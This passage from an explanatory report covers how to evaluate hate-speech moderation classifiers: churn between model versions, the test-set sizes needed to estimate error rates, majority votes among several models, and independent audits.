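The new system corrects 60 + 50 = 110 mistakes and makes 30 + 40 = 70 new ones, so it is better overall. The editors should read the 70 comments that it newly gets wrong. If most of the 40 new false positives quote an insult to criticise it, for example, the editors could send comments with quotations to a moderator. If the people labelling the comments can't agree, the rule probably needs another sentence.

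Any update will probably cause some negative flips. The 2023 paper found that eliminating them was infeasible even between successive stages of training a single model on a small dataset.

A provider can estimate some of the churn before it chooses a replacement model. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, do this by examining the whole set of nearly equally accurate models that might replace the current one. An API customer can't do this because it has access only to the model the provider releases. It also can't rely on figures for how verdicts vary with the seed, because *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* compared that variation with churn on real datasets and found that they are distinct. Customers therefore have to run the old and new systems side by side while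 both are available.

### How many texts a test needs

A supplier might advertise that its system made no false positives on 300 acceptable texts. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. On a forum with 98,000 acceptable comments, a 1% rate would mean 980 wrong flags. As a rule of thumb, a test of *n* texts with no errors rules out only rates above 3/*n*, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 texts with no errors.

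If the system does make errors, the number of texts needed for a margin of error *m* is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating a proportion to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes a sample of 385 texts in the worst case, when the true proportion is 50%. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to decide how many machine-made labels people should check. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 acceptable texts. A newspaper that wants separate figures for German and Italian needs that many in each language.

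Miss rates take more labelling to measure. If 2% of comments break the rule, the newspaper must label about 19,000 random comments to find 385 that do. It can reduce this work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring comments and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It still needs a random sample of low-scoring comments, because implicit hate speech tends to score low.

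Churn, by contrast, needs no labels at all, only two sets of verdicts. Even a small newspaper can measure it on 10,000 comments.

### Fixed versions and open models

Requesting a dated model takes no extra work, but it protects against model changes only until the provider retires that version. For new research projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend clearly versioned models that anyone can download.

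Such models can be cheap to run. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes classifiers for German tweets built from several downloadable models. One with 7 billion parameters took 0.42 seconds per tweet on an 11-gigabyte graphics card, or about 200,000 tweets a day. That is plenty for a newspaper, though far too slow for a large social network. The newspaper would also need someone to maintain the software, and would have to preserve it along with the model.

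A frozen model also gets worse as language changes, because it isn't trained on new slurs or coded terms. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed updates for this reason, and object only that Jigsaw made them without announcing them. A sensible compromise is to freeze the model, replace it on a schedule, and publish a comparison of the old and new versions each time.

### Majority votes

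Another remedy is to take the majority decision of several models. This works well against differences that come only from the seed. Gomez and colleagues report an average split of 14% to 86% on texts where their versions disagreed. At that split, two versions picked at random would disagree 24% of the time, but two separate panels of nine would reach different majorities less than 1% of the time.

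Some texts divide the models almost evenly, and even a large panel's result can change on those. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) has the panel abstain unless a statistical test shows a clear majority. At the 5% level, nine models reach a decision only if they split 9–0 or 8–1. Five models always abstain, even when they all agree, because five coin flips all land the same way 6% of the time.

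In tests on medical images, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that larger panels of models gave more consistent verdicts but left more cases undecided. A platform using such a panel would have to send the undecided cases to its moderators.

Small panels of models are still useful for finding unstable verdicts. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), going from one model to five produced most of the gain, and adding five more helped only modestly. That study used small language models to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

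#### Steadier but not much more accurate

A vote among different models can be steady and still wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran six systems, including OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard 3, on 14,385 posts from HateXplain that people had labelled as either hateful or normal:

| Votes needed to flag | Accuracy | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 78.4% | 35% | 4% |
| 4 of 6 | 82.6% | 24% | 8% |
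| 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 13% | 21% |
| 6 of 6 | 67.6% | 4% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 81.7% | 29% | 5% |

(The false-positive rates follow from the paper's other figures.)

When four votes were required, the panel beat its best member by less than one percentage point and used six queries instead of one. The number of votes required matters far more, since raising it from four to six increases the miss rate from 8% to 69%. The record should therefore include this number, just as it includes a threshold.

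The choice of models also affects how much content is flagged. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), four open models classified the same 240,647 texts. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 0.19% of them as hate and Gemma 2 9B labeled 6.03%, about 32 times as many. A vote among the four models flagged 1.96%, but a panel with two models like Gemma would presumably have flagged more.

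Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then *k* models are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

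The panel scored 72.0% on that dataset and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the main dataset's items, and no way of counting votes can correct those. Voting also lowered accuracy in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

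*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on what they are compared with. Two models that both fail on hard items will share errors even if neither influenced the other. Kohli tried to adjust for difficulty, using how much people disagreed about each item, and most of the panel's shortfall remained. The cause of the shared errors hardly matters to a platform, because the panel's vote is wrong either way.

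The best evidence in favour of voting comes from Steigerwald and colleagues. Their panels of nine models came first in all four tasks of a 2026 competition on harmful German tweets, including calls to action and criminal defamation. The team trained its own models and favoured ones whose errors were only weakly related, which may explain the better result. But every system they submitted was a panel, so the official scores don't show how much the voting added. Training raised even the largest model's score by an average of 20 points over prompting alone.

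Those panels also took a lot of computing to develop. Steigerwald and colleagues trained 469 models, which took about 4,000 hours on graphics processors, and a panel takes 6 to 13 seconds per tweet if its members run one after another. All the tweets came from a single right-wing extremist network, and Steigerwald and colleagues warn that the panels need to be validated again for use anywhere else.

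Voting also complicates the record. With six commercial models, the newspaper must track six versions and six retirement dates. If each model lasts two years, the panel's membership changes every four months on average, and each change requires a new comparison.

### Shared benchmarks and repeated audits

Every supplier could run the same public test and publish the results. Hartmann and colleagues cite MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains a versioned AI safety benchmark, as an example of how to govern shared tools. In 2022 it took over Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta, which sets a precedent for keeping a tool running after its owner moves on. Hartmann and colleagues also call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group on measuring toxicity, which would archive benchmarks too. The researchers want several institutions to share the cost but give no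 estimate of it, and nobody has worked out who would pay.

A public benchmark's definition of hate speech may differ from the newspaper's, and its texts can end up in the training data of the models it tests. The benchmark also has to be independent of those models. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then used Perspective to evaluate the models trained on those labels, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score well for repeating them.

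Shared benchmarks are therefore best for narrowing down the choice of supplier. After that, the newspaper's own test set is more informative, and rerunning it every month costs little. At the prices in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, 10,000 comments of 300 characters would have cost $3 at Amazon, $4 at Microsoft and $15 at Google. OpenAI's endpoint was free and allowed 25 queries a second, so the set would have taken about seven minutes. If 180 verdicts have changed, a moderator who spends 20 seconds on each can check them in an hour.

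For a general language model, the newspaper should first run the set twice on the same day. If 5% of verdicts differ between those two runs, a 5% difference a month later is not evidence of an update. A small set can also miss real changes. If no verdict changes across 300 comments, the true rate of change could still be about 1%, by the same calculation as for false positives. The update that changed a tenth of Perspective's verdicts on one dataset would have been obvious in the first rerun.

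The newspaper's own audits won't satisfy a reader who distrusts the newspaper. Hartmann and colleagues want auditors who are independent of whoever maintains the system, and a public account of what changed after each finding. They argue that newer methods need few enough queries to make outside audits practical. But an outsider who can query the supplier's model can test only that model unless the newspaper also publishes its threshold, its prompt and what it does with flagged comments. Publishing those parts of the record would take the newspaper almost no effort.
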